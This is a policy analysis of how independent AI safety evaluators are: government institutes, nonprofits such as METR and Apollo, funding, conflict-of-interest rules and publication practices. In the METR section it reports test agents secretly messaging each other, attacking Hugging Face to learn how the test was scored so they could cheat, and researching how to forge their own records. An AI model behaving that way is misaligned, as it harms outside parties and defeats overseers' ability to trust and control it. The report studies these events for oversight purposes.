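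The report is weaker evidence that AISI would stand up to a developer. OpenAI had already given both models its "Critical" rating for cyber risk, and AISI said its result supported the rating. A company may not mind confirmation of what it has already disclosed, and some customers will be impressed by a model with such skills. AISI would show its independence more clearly by reporting that a developer had underestimated a danger or overstated how well its safeguards worked. AISI also needed OpenAI's cooperation to study the models without safeguards, and OpenAI could refuse next time.

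Two days earlier, AISI's directors had warned the Prime Minister that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they stressed that they were highly uncertain (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This was a blunt message to an industry that AISI relies on for access, but the main warnings were about the technology in general, which is less risky for AISI than singling out one company.

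Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter, which supported his plan to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Publishing it would have tested AISI's independence from ministers more if it had undermined their plans. An institute that depends on ministers for money could also be tempted to exaggerate dangers, since frightening results make a larger budget easier to defend. Nothing in the Zero Energy report suggests that AISI did this, and AISI stated the limits that made its result less frightening. The possibility is still a reason for other evaluators to repeat AISI's tests.

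TIME reported in January 2025 that AISI, citing security and intellectual property, often did not publish its results or reveal whether companies had acted on them. Both reasons are legitimate, since instructions for getting a model to help with a biological weapon should stay secret, and companies will share less if AISI publishes their trade secrets. But AISI could give the same reasons for withholding a finding that is merely embarrassing.

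The tests AISI had not disclosed included one of Google's Gemini Ultra before its release. Two people with knowledge of the test told TIME that it had found no significant new risks. AISI's undisclosed results were therefore not all bad, but outsiders still couldn't tell how often its tests found serious problems or whether it was more likely to publish findings about some companies than others. By then AISI had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their release.

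Developers can also keep information secret. In the parliamentary session on 30 November, Liam Byrne, the MP questioning Burnham, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in another evaluator's publication about how it used AI to keep AI safe. Readers can't easily judge such redactions without knowing who asked for them and why.

AISI could make its record much easier to judge without revealing dangerous methods. It could publicly list every model it tests, with the dates, the type of access and whether it has released the results. For each report, it could state whether the developer saw a draft, what changes the developer requested and which of them AISI accepted. If it withheld information for security reasons, it could say when it would review that decision. Researchers could then check whether AISI treated developers differently depending on their access agreements,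 their investments in Britain or whether they had previously employed AISI staff.

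## The US testing centre: a small budget and political control

Taxpayers fund the US government's AI testing centre, as they fund Britain's AISI. The centre received $10 million a year from fiscal year 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. During that time, the Trump administration renamed it twice, it had several leaders, and officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Budget cuts therefore can't explain the change in its independence.

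### Two changes of name

The Biden administration set up the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST was a sensible place for AI testing because it doesn't regulate AI companies and its reputation depends on measuring things accurately. But the Commerce Department exists largely to help American business, and the president chooses its head.

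In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary: "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the centre was expected to switch from AI safety to speeding up AI, but it kept evaluating models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In May 2026 it expanded its testing agreements with developers.

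By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and he also created a Super Intelligence Force led by four senior officials. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research, a role it has had since it was renamed in 2025. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons. It is also supposed to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

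The same small organisation therefore tests American models and defends their makers abroad. If its testers found that an American model was dangerous, their colleagues would find it harder to argue to the EU that its rules were unnecessary. The centre also assesses models from "adversary" countries, and a damaging result for one of those models would suit both of its roles. A body that only tested models would not have this conflict, though nobody has shown that the conflict has changed a finding.

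### What $10 million a year buys

The centre has about one-eighth the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The extra money promised to AISI, spread over three years, would make the British budget about 14 times the US centre's.

To illustrate a $10 million budget with invented costs, suppose that each technical employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and office space, and that computing and outside specialists take 40% of the budget. The remaining $6 million would pay for 24 people. They would have to test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, compare American models with foreign ones, look for hidden back doors in the foreign ones and work on international standards. With $100 million, the centre could employ 240 people on the same assumptions.

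Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California who supports the centre, told a House hearing in July 2026 that it would eventually need close to $100 million a year. His figure is an estimate, not a costed plan, and he had said a month earlier that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed at the hearing that it "can certainly benefit from more resources".

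Kratsios said that the government struggles to recruit testers who could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted to bring talented people in for "tours of duty". That might be the only way to get some of them, but a tester who comes for two years will soon be thinking about the next job, which could well be with a developer. Evidence from patent examiners suggests that the prospect of another job is most dangerous when people judge the work of a company they hope to join.

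OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, ABC News reported. A developer can have good reasons to want this, since a tester with enough staff works faster and makes fewer mistakes. But if companies' lobbying helped to raise the centre's budget tenfold, its managers might worry that a harsh report would lose them the companies' support, even though Congress would still decide the amount.

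### Collin Burns's brief appointment

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run the centre. Burns, a researcher, had worked at OpenAI and, most recently, at Anthropic. Within days the department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

Accounts differ on whether Burns had started work. Mitchell's sources said he was still in the "onboarding process" when the department picked Fall. ABC News reported he was hired and then fired within days, while Axios said he was reportedly pushed out after four days in the job.

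The department told Mitchell only that it had decided to go in a different direction. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes the removal to Burns's ties to Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the administration because it had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. Yet the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's newest model, so the government did not treat every connection with the company as a danger.

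If the reported reason is correct, Burns lost the post because he had worked for a company that was out of favour. There is a good argument against letting someone who has just left a developer run the body that tests it, but that argument applies equally to a recruit from any other leading lab, and the department could have considered it before choosing Burns.

Research on the revolving door mostly looks for leniency towards former or future employers. But a tester who has seen a director lose the job over ties to Anthropic might be harder on Anthropic, or easier on companies that get on well with the White House. Comparing the centre's results with AISI's on the same models could reveal this bias, but only if both bodies published them.

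### Chris Fall's three months

Fall's background did not raise the problem of ties to a lab. In May he called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI. On 20 July, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that he had resigned. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, wrote that he left at a delicate moment for federal technology policy. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became the centre's acting director, and he still held both jobs in November.

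Fall's resignation alone does not show political pressure. The centre had also been losing influence. Earlier in July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software weaknesses across federal agencies. NDTV noted that the Commerce Department was a named participant but the centre was not, although testing AI for cyber risks is one of the centre's main tasks.

The lack of a permanent leader may matter more than the reason for it. An acting director who also runs all of NIST has less time to argue with the White House over a particular report. Raman would also have more to lose from such an argument than someone who ran only the testing centre, because the rest of NIST's work depends on the administration's goodwill too.

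### The reported order to stop publishing

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes this as a pause while the government put a new executive order into effect.

Trump had signed the order a week earlier. It directed the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

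In a letter dated 26 June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the administration to allow the centre's research to be published "to the extent possible". He accepted that the NSA had an important role, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese systems. His case was mainly about American competitiveness, which shows that some supporters of publication are not especially worried about AI companies' influence. He addressed the letter to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who both work for the White House. He only sent a copy to Lutnick, whose department runs the centre.

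The centre did publish some results after the reported order. In July it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers another Chinese model, followed six days later.

The centre may have published reports on Chinese models and not American ones because of differences in access. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so the centre did not need the developer's permission to test it and had no confidential access to protect. Another possible explanation is that the administration only wanted to publicise a rival country's weaknesses. The favourable findings on GLM-5.2 are some evidence against that, because officials with that aim would have had little reason to release them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as capable overall as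 GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only six months earlier. NIST (2026) added that it seemed potentially harder to hijack than the other Chinese open-weight models the centre had evaluated.

By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News, and members of Congress had been asking since August about the lack of reports. Some secrecy is reasonable, but AISI's December report on OpenAI's models gave the public a useful account of a serious cyber danger without explaining how to repeat the attacks. The American centre could presumably write similar reports, though it may work with more classified information.

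### Closer to the White House

In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross (summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre, which would have been around the time Burns lost the job. A White House official said the move was needed because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

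The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions.

Supporters of the arrangement think it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have some grounds for this, since the centre had been left out of Gold Eagle while it answered only to the Commerce Department, and Kratsios had already told Congress that it needed more resources. If a test revealed an urgent danger, staff with direct access to the White House could also more quickly warn the people able to act on it.

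Critics fear that the White House will alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. The administration wants American companies to win a race with China, which gives it a reason to prefer reassuring results. It has also been secretive about testing. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had not yet released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for key documents about the framework. The White House later refused to hand them over despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

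Both sides could be right, because the centre might gain influence inside the government while the public learns less about what it finds. That would be a reasonable trade if officials acted on its warnings, but outsiders could not check whether they did. There is no public evidence so far that the White House has changed a finding. The reported order to stop publishing is stronger evidence of political control than the new reporting line, because it affected what the public could read.

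The informality of the arrangement is itself a problem. If a White House official phones to suggest removing a paragraph, there may be no record of who asked for the change or why. The centre could reduce this risk by having its technical staff sign off a final version of each report before any political appointee sees it, and by logging later changes. Inspectors or members of Congress could then compare that version with the edited one, even if the report stayed classified.

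### Conflict rules for recruits from AI companies

The centre's permanent staff are federal employees, so they must follow the government's ordinary conflict-of-interest laws. Section 208 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime for them to take part in a particular matter, such as an evaluation of one company's model, if it would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse or a child under 18. An employee with such an interest can stand aside, get a waiver or sell the holding.

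The exemption for small holdings in listed companies does not cover shares in private companies. Many people who leave AI start-ups own such shares. Selling them can mean a large tax bill, so the government may issue a certificate that postpones tax on the gain if the seller puts the money into government bonds or diversified funds. For example, a recruit who bought shares for $100,000 and sold them for $1 million could postpone tax on the $900,000 gain. The certificate does not help a recruit if the company restricts sales of its shares. That recruit would have to stay out of work that affects the company, which could exclude them from much of the centre's testing.

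A tester who owns shares in one lab may also have a reason to be harsh on its rivals, since a bad report on a rival might raise the value of those shares. Government lawyers would have to decide whether that effect was direct enough for the law to apply. It would be simpler for a small testing centre to require everyone who works on evaluations to sell all their holdings in frontier developers.

Under federal ethics rules, employees should also generally stay out of specific matters in which a former employer is a party for one year after leaving it, if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. The agency can allow an exception if it needs the employee's work badly enough. Bias among the SEC's accountants lasted longer than a year, but a centre with so few testers could struggle to keep recruits away from their old lab's models for several years.

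These rules could have dealt with Burns's ties to Anthropic without removing him. He could have sold any shares he had and let a deputy handle Anthropic's models for a year. This would have been awkward for a director, because Anthropic is one of the most important companies the centre tests, but it would have been a more limited response than removing him. The same remedy would have been available for a director from OpenAI or Google.

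An employee negotiating for a job must stay out of matters that affect the possible employer. This rule would stop a tester from evaluating a lab's model while negotiating with that lab, but it would not automatically end the tester's access to secret tests. After leaving, staff face the same limits on contacting the government as former SEC lawyers. The limits exempt purely scientific or technical information that former officials provide under procedures the agency accepts. This exemption is sensible for most scientists, but it could cover much of what a former AI tester would want to discuss with the centre.

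Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's first director, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year. While she was director, the centre and AISI published their critical findings on the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude. That doesn't suggest she was protecting a future employer, though it is only one case and the work was joint. People have also moved in the other direction, including Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who became the centre's head of AI safety in 2024.

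### What the pending bills would change

The executive branch created the centre, so a president could abolish it without asking Congress. Obernolte's bill would put it into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee approved the bill in June, and FedScoop reported that the vote was unanimous.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the centre's current budget but less than a quarter of AISI's £66 million. Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise this to $100 million, then withdrew it. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. Even if the bill passed, the centre would not automatically receive the full amount, because Congress normally authorises a programme in one law and votes the money for it in another.

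Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, have introduced a broader bill. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would give NIST 90 days to establish a Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation, whose name is close to the one the administration dropped in 2026. The centre would assess AI systems using public information or information that companies chose to provide. It would gain no new enforcement powers, so a developer could still refuse to cooperate.

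The Senate bill would also raise the number of "critical technical experts" NIST can hire under a special authority from 15 to 30, and extend that authority until the end of 2035. The limit applies to the whole of NIST, so the testing centre would have to share these posts with other programmes. Still, 15 more specialists would make a noticeable difference to a centre of its size.

The bill's rules on publication are less helpful to the centre's independence. A company that shared information voluntarily could decide which parts were confidential. Only the company and the centre could see those parts, which would be exempt from freedom of information law. NIST's director could release combined information with identifying details removed. These rules might encourage companies to share more, and on a literal reading they would keep the confidential material from the White House. But a developer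 could label as confidential the details readers would need to judge a damaging report about its model.

If the Senate bill had been law in 2026, it would probably have prevented few of that year's events. The section that establishes the centre requires it to publish tools and methods, but not the results of its tests on particular models. The section also gives the centre's head no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. The administration could still have replaced Burns, ordered a halt to model reports and asked staff to consult the White House.

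Congress could also require the centre to publish a summary of every evaluation within, say, 90 days. If officials withheld something for security reasons, they would have to tell the relevant committees what it was and who decided to withhold it. This may be a more dependable safeguard than protecting the director's job, because American courts have in recent years limited Congress's power to stop a president from dismissing agency heads.

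Both bills were still pending in early December 2026. If Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. After the November elections, FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026) described Lofgren as the expected leader of the House science committee, so a new version of Obernolte's bill could start with a larger budget than $20 million. The Senate would still have to pass it, and the president could veto it.

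## Private evaluators: METR, Apollo Research and the rules they set themselves

Politicians have no direct say over who runs a private evaluator or what it publishes. But a private evaluator has no guaranteed budget, so it must raise its own money and decide what to accept from the companies it tests. METR and Apollo Research, two of the best known, have chosen almost opposite policies.

### How METR pays for its work

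METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on course to lose control of their AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. It has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Most of its income comes from donations. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at TED. Other donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard and Sijbrandij foundations, and Longview Philanthropy, which pools money from many people. AISI also donates to METR, and METR has a small contract to advise the EU AI Office.

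METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies, and it turns down gifts from people who work at frontier developers. In an earlier fundraising post, however, METR's founder, writing as elizabethbarnes, said it was open to donations from individual lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR was right to tighten this rule, which would have let people with a stake in the tested companies provide nearly half of its budget. But it gave up money it could have used, because it competes with the labs for staff and, according to the post, fundraising limited its recruiting.

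METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the small pieces of text that companies count to measure and charge for use of a model. Some are for testing the developer's own model, and without them METR would have to pay the developer to examine it. According to the founder's post, several labs also gave METR free access for research unrelated to any particular evaluation. That is closer to a grant, since METR would otherwise have to pay for the access out of donations.

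The blogger Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that an evaluator that accepts tokens worth millions of dollars from a developer is not independent, even if it refuses cash. This seems too strict for tokens used to test that developer's model, but fair for tokens used for research, which the developer could withdraw after a damaging report. METR could reduce the worry by publishing the value of the tokens it gets from each company and buying its research tokens with donors' money.

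### What a few large donors could do

Gyges also questions METR's links to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a leading funder of charitable work on AI. Coefficient's main backers have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR does not name Coefficient among its donors, but Gyges reports that METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but admits having no proof.

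If each of METR's roughly 35 employees cost $300,000 a year (a made-up figure for illustration), $10 million would cover them for almost a year. An evaluator would hesitate to upset a funder of that size. It is less clear that donors with shares in Anthropic would want a lenient report. For their shares to influence METR's findings, they would have to care more about the value of those shares than about the risks they are paying METR to study, and METR would have to guess this and act on it.

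Donors are more likely to affect METR's choice of topics, as foundations can in any field they fund. Staff can also bring a funder's priorities with them. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, led Coefficient's technical AI safety programme in 2024, according to her METR staff page, *Ajeya Cotra*.

Depending on donors who fear a catastrophe could make an evaluator too harsh, because those donors might lose interest after several reports that found little danger. Having many donors helps only if no single donor gives too large a share. METR's funding page lists its donors but not how much each gave. Publishing the amounts would let readers judge whether METR depends too much on any one of them.

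### Apollo Research and commercial testers

Apollo Research studies "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Apollo thinks evaluators should charge for their work, and its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks clients to pay a fair market price. It refuses payment that depends on an evaluation's results, and it does not accept grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in evaluating it.

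Charging a market price is better than working for free in one respect, because an evaluator that can cover its costs is less likely to cut a test short. It also makes the evaluator's relationship with the developer easy to understand. But Apollo's ban on pay that depends on results only rules out a bonus for a clean report. The developer can still hire a different evaluator after an unfavorable report, as factories in Gujarat could with their auditors.

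Apollo describes its approach as suitable until the field is mature enough for other ways of paying evaluators. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which can raise money by selling shares. Apollo's rule would stop a developer it tests from buying shares, but an investment fund that owned shares in both Apollo and a developer might still prefer friendly relations between the two.

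Apollo also treats every project as highly confidential at first, and staff have to justify releasing more information. As with AISI's unpublished tests, outsiders can't easily tell whether a result stayed secret because it was dangerous or because a client disliked it.

Other testers are ordinary businesses. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many existing evaluations measure only performance and ignore questions such as how often a model writes insecure code. His company sells evaluations, but the point is relevant to its clients, who have to use the code. A tester working for a buyer has less reason to please the developer, but the buyer may not want a strict result either, as happens with credit ratings.

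### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was running cyber tests on tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test would be scored, so that the agents could cheat. OpenAI then let outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved.

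Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR worked at OpenAI's offices for six days with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits. The credits paid for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read transcripts that were far too long for three people to read. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis. METR therefore relied on OpenAI's product as well as its goodwill. A model from another company could have checked a sample if OpenAI had allowed it to see the transcripts.

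OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover. The agreed questions did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had gone, or whether the company's planned fixes were good enough. Answers to those questions could have embarrassed OpenAI's managers more than an account of what the agents did.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR's private report contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. METR said that nothing OpenAI removed was important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

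After comments from OpenAI, METR also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone. In a footnote, it said that its work depends on good relations with companies and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its main conclusions. This is unusually direct evidence that the need for access can affect what an evaluator publishes, even when, like METR, it took no fee.

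The report was still unflattering. It described agents researching how to forge their own records, and it set out the gaps in METR's evidence. When METR pointed out that its data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back twice and increased the number of transcripts from about 285 to 1,300. But OpenAI had already disclosed the attack, so it had less to lose from a critical report than a company whose problem was still secret.

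### Paul Christiano's appointment

The public dispute in September was mostly about a lead investigator's marriage to Paul Christiano, which Curi reported. Christiano had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, which controls the company and owns a large stake in it.

Paul Christiano has worked for a developer, an evaluator and the government. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project called ARC Evals. METR's web page *Paul Christiano* describes him as a former adviser and board member who no longer has any role there. He joined the US government's testing centre in 2024 and was still a senior technical adviser when OpenAI appointed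 him to its board.

He also sits on OpenAI's safety and security committee. The OpenAI Foundation said that in his government role he would stay out of all model evaluations and anything else related to OpenAI. Recusing himself from all evaluations makes sense, because an OpenAI board member would also have a conflict when judging a competitor's model. But recusal can't remove what anyone in his position already knows about the government's undisclosed tests.

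A METR spokesperson responded to the criticism that Christiano joined OpenAI's board after the investigation had ended. METR's team finished its last visit on 16 August and published the report on 26 August, and OpenAI announced the appointment on 9 September. This rules out the worst case, in which an investigator examined a company while their spouse sat on its board. But board appointments often take weeks to arrange, and the announcement does not include the date discussions began. If they began before the report was finished, the investigator's family had a possible future tie to OpenAI during the work. METR or OpenAI could settle this by publishing the date.

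It's also hard to say which way such a tie would bias the investigator, since someone about to join a safety committee might want the fullest possible account of a serious incident. There is no evidence that the marriage changed a finding, and the footnote about relations with companies is a better-documented reason for concern.

METR's policy is to disclose in its reports on companies any conflicts of interest it has not been able to mitigate. The report on the Hugging Face attack had no separate section on conflicts. If every such report had a standard section listing the relevant jobs, shares and job discussions of the investigators and their partners, readers would not have to learn about a connection from a news story.

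### Effective altruism and a small field

Critics also objected to METR's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI. Curi found that some White House officials and AI executives saw the existing safety groups as too close to the leading developers. These two criticisms suggest different biases. Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe is unlikely to overlook a dangerous model because of that belief, and may even exaggerate the danger, but might trust a developer whose staff share the same fears.

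Gyges argues against using METR to check Anthropic, partly because of METR's ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client firm would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

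AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the labs are well suited to testing models. This is a good argument for letting METR hire them, but not for assigning them to cases involving their friends, family or recent employer. METR has so few staff that it would have to turn down some work or hire more people to avoid such assignments.

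Gyges's other objections would apply even if nobody at METR knew anyone at a lab. In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them with supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access. METR is also tiny compared with a company that employs thousands of people. Embedded evaluators could still find problems that nobody outside the company would otherwise hear about, but they would need some protection if they did.

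Some alternatives would replace one conflict of interest with another. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. The labs would have the expertise, but each would have a commercial reason to find fault with its competitor's models and to learn its secrets.

### Conditions for evaluators who work inside developers

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks all frontier developers to embed independent evaluators and sets out terms that would make the evaluators' findings credible. More than 100 people signed it on 18 September, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluation organisations, which could gain work if developers agreed.

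The first requirement is that a developer should not own or govern the evaluator, which would prevent it from replacing the evaluator's managers after a bad report. The wording does not clearly cover a small shareholding, or an investor or donor with money in both organisations.

Evaluators should also have no other significant commercial business with the developer. An evaluator that earned more from consulting for a company than from testing its models might soften a report to protect the larger contract. The letter does not define "significant", and it is unclear whether free tokens for an evaluator's own research would count.

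An evaluator should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings. Apollo already follows this rule, but the rule does not stop a developer from hiring a more lenient evaluator next time.

Under the letter's terms, the evaluator should have full editorial control, with a time-limited process for redacting material to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. OpenAI had broader powers over METR's report, since it could remove any non-public information. But intellectual property can cover a great deal, and the letter's terms might well have also allowed OpenAI to limit quotations from the agents' reasoning, which it did on those grounds.

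Evaluators should disclose their conflicts of interest, try to reduce them, and be open about their methods, their access and the terms of the work. Readers would then know if a developer had excluded an important question. They would learn of a conflict involving an investigator's spouse only if the evaluator's definition of a conflict covered spouses, and disclosure would not remove the conflict.

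The letter also asks for several evaluators with different expertise, direct contact with the company's board, and the same access as the company's senior risk assessors. It says evaluators should have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and enough secure funding to keep operating after an unwelcome finding. These terms would help with the pressures METR described in its footnote, but the letter does not specify who would provide the money or how the protections would be enforced.

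The letter also does not call for someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator, or for any limit on evaluators taking jobs at companies they have tested. The experiment in Gujarat and the research on patent examiners suggest that choosing the evaluator and offering its staff future jobs are two of the most important ways to influence it. A developer could meet all the letter's specific conditions and still pick a friendly evaluator and later hire its best staff.

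The letter says some evaluators have already begun using a related standard called AEF-1, and cites METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* as one example. In that report, METR said it had tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. Customers and lawmakers would find such comparisons useful. METR stood by its conclusions and said future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure.

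### Do companies act on outside findings?

An evaluator can be independent and still have no effect on the company it tests. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined how companies and governments responded to outside evaluations. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

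The researchers classified 211 of those findings as adverse, meaning that tests had revealed a potential safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, judged by the standards of developers' own safety policies. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. The researchers then looked for a public statement in which the company described a specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard, and credited the finding. They found no such statement for 154 of the 179, or 86%.

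The 86% figure may overstate how many serious findings companies ignored, because a developer that quietly fixed a problem, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems with no recorded response, they would have left 43% of the 179 serious findings unaddressed. The study shows more reliably that outsiders usually can't tell what companies did about a finding. Governments left a clearer record. The researchers found some influence on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but binding action in only one case.

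These figures are weak evidence of whether the evaluators were independent. A developer might ignore an independent evaluator's findings, but promptly fix a minor flaw reported by an evaluator that had agreed not to look for major ones. Judging evaluators by how often companies act on their findings could even make the evaluators less independent, because they could improve their record by reporting only problems that a company was willing to fix.

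The researchers want formal procedures for access, company responses, fixes and follow-up checks, like those in industries such as drugs and transport. Requiring companies to reply publicly to every serious finding would show whether they were acting on those findings. Evaluators would also have less need to stay on good terms with a company to get an answer.

The same collection of reports, in which about 19% of findings were adverse, could help test evaluators' independence. Researchers could compare the share of adverse findings among evaluators that charge developers, those that accept only free tokens and those that take nothing, using reports on the same models. They would have to match similar tests, because different evaluators look for different dangers. The comparison would still miss any finding that an evaluator had agreed not to publish.

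## A standards body and auditors paid for by AI companies

METR and Apollo Research each wrote their own rules on taking money from AI developers. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a much larger organisation that would test every frontier model before its release in the United States. The AI industry would pay for most of it. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that sets and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The brokerage industry pays for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it.

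### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that funding for the new body would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry". He wanted the money to attract excellent technical staff and pay for computing power. The board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, which shares models that anyone can download. He did not specify in the essay how many seats each group would get, but he told an interviewer that independent members should hold a majority, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

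The body would use benchmark scores to decide which models counted as frontier models, and would update the benchmarks as AI improved. It would test those models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, attempts to get around safeguards, and signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests related to national security. It would also test foreign and open-source models that scored highly enough, but weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

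At first, developers would volunteer their models for review "up to 30 days before release". Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could hand over a model three days before release and still be taking part. A minimum period would better protect testers from being rushed.

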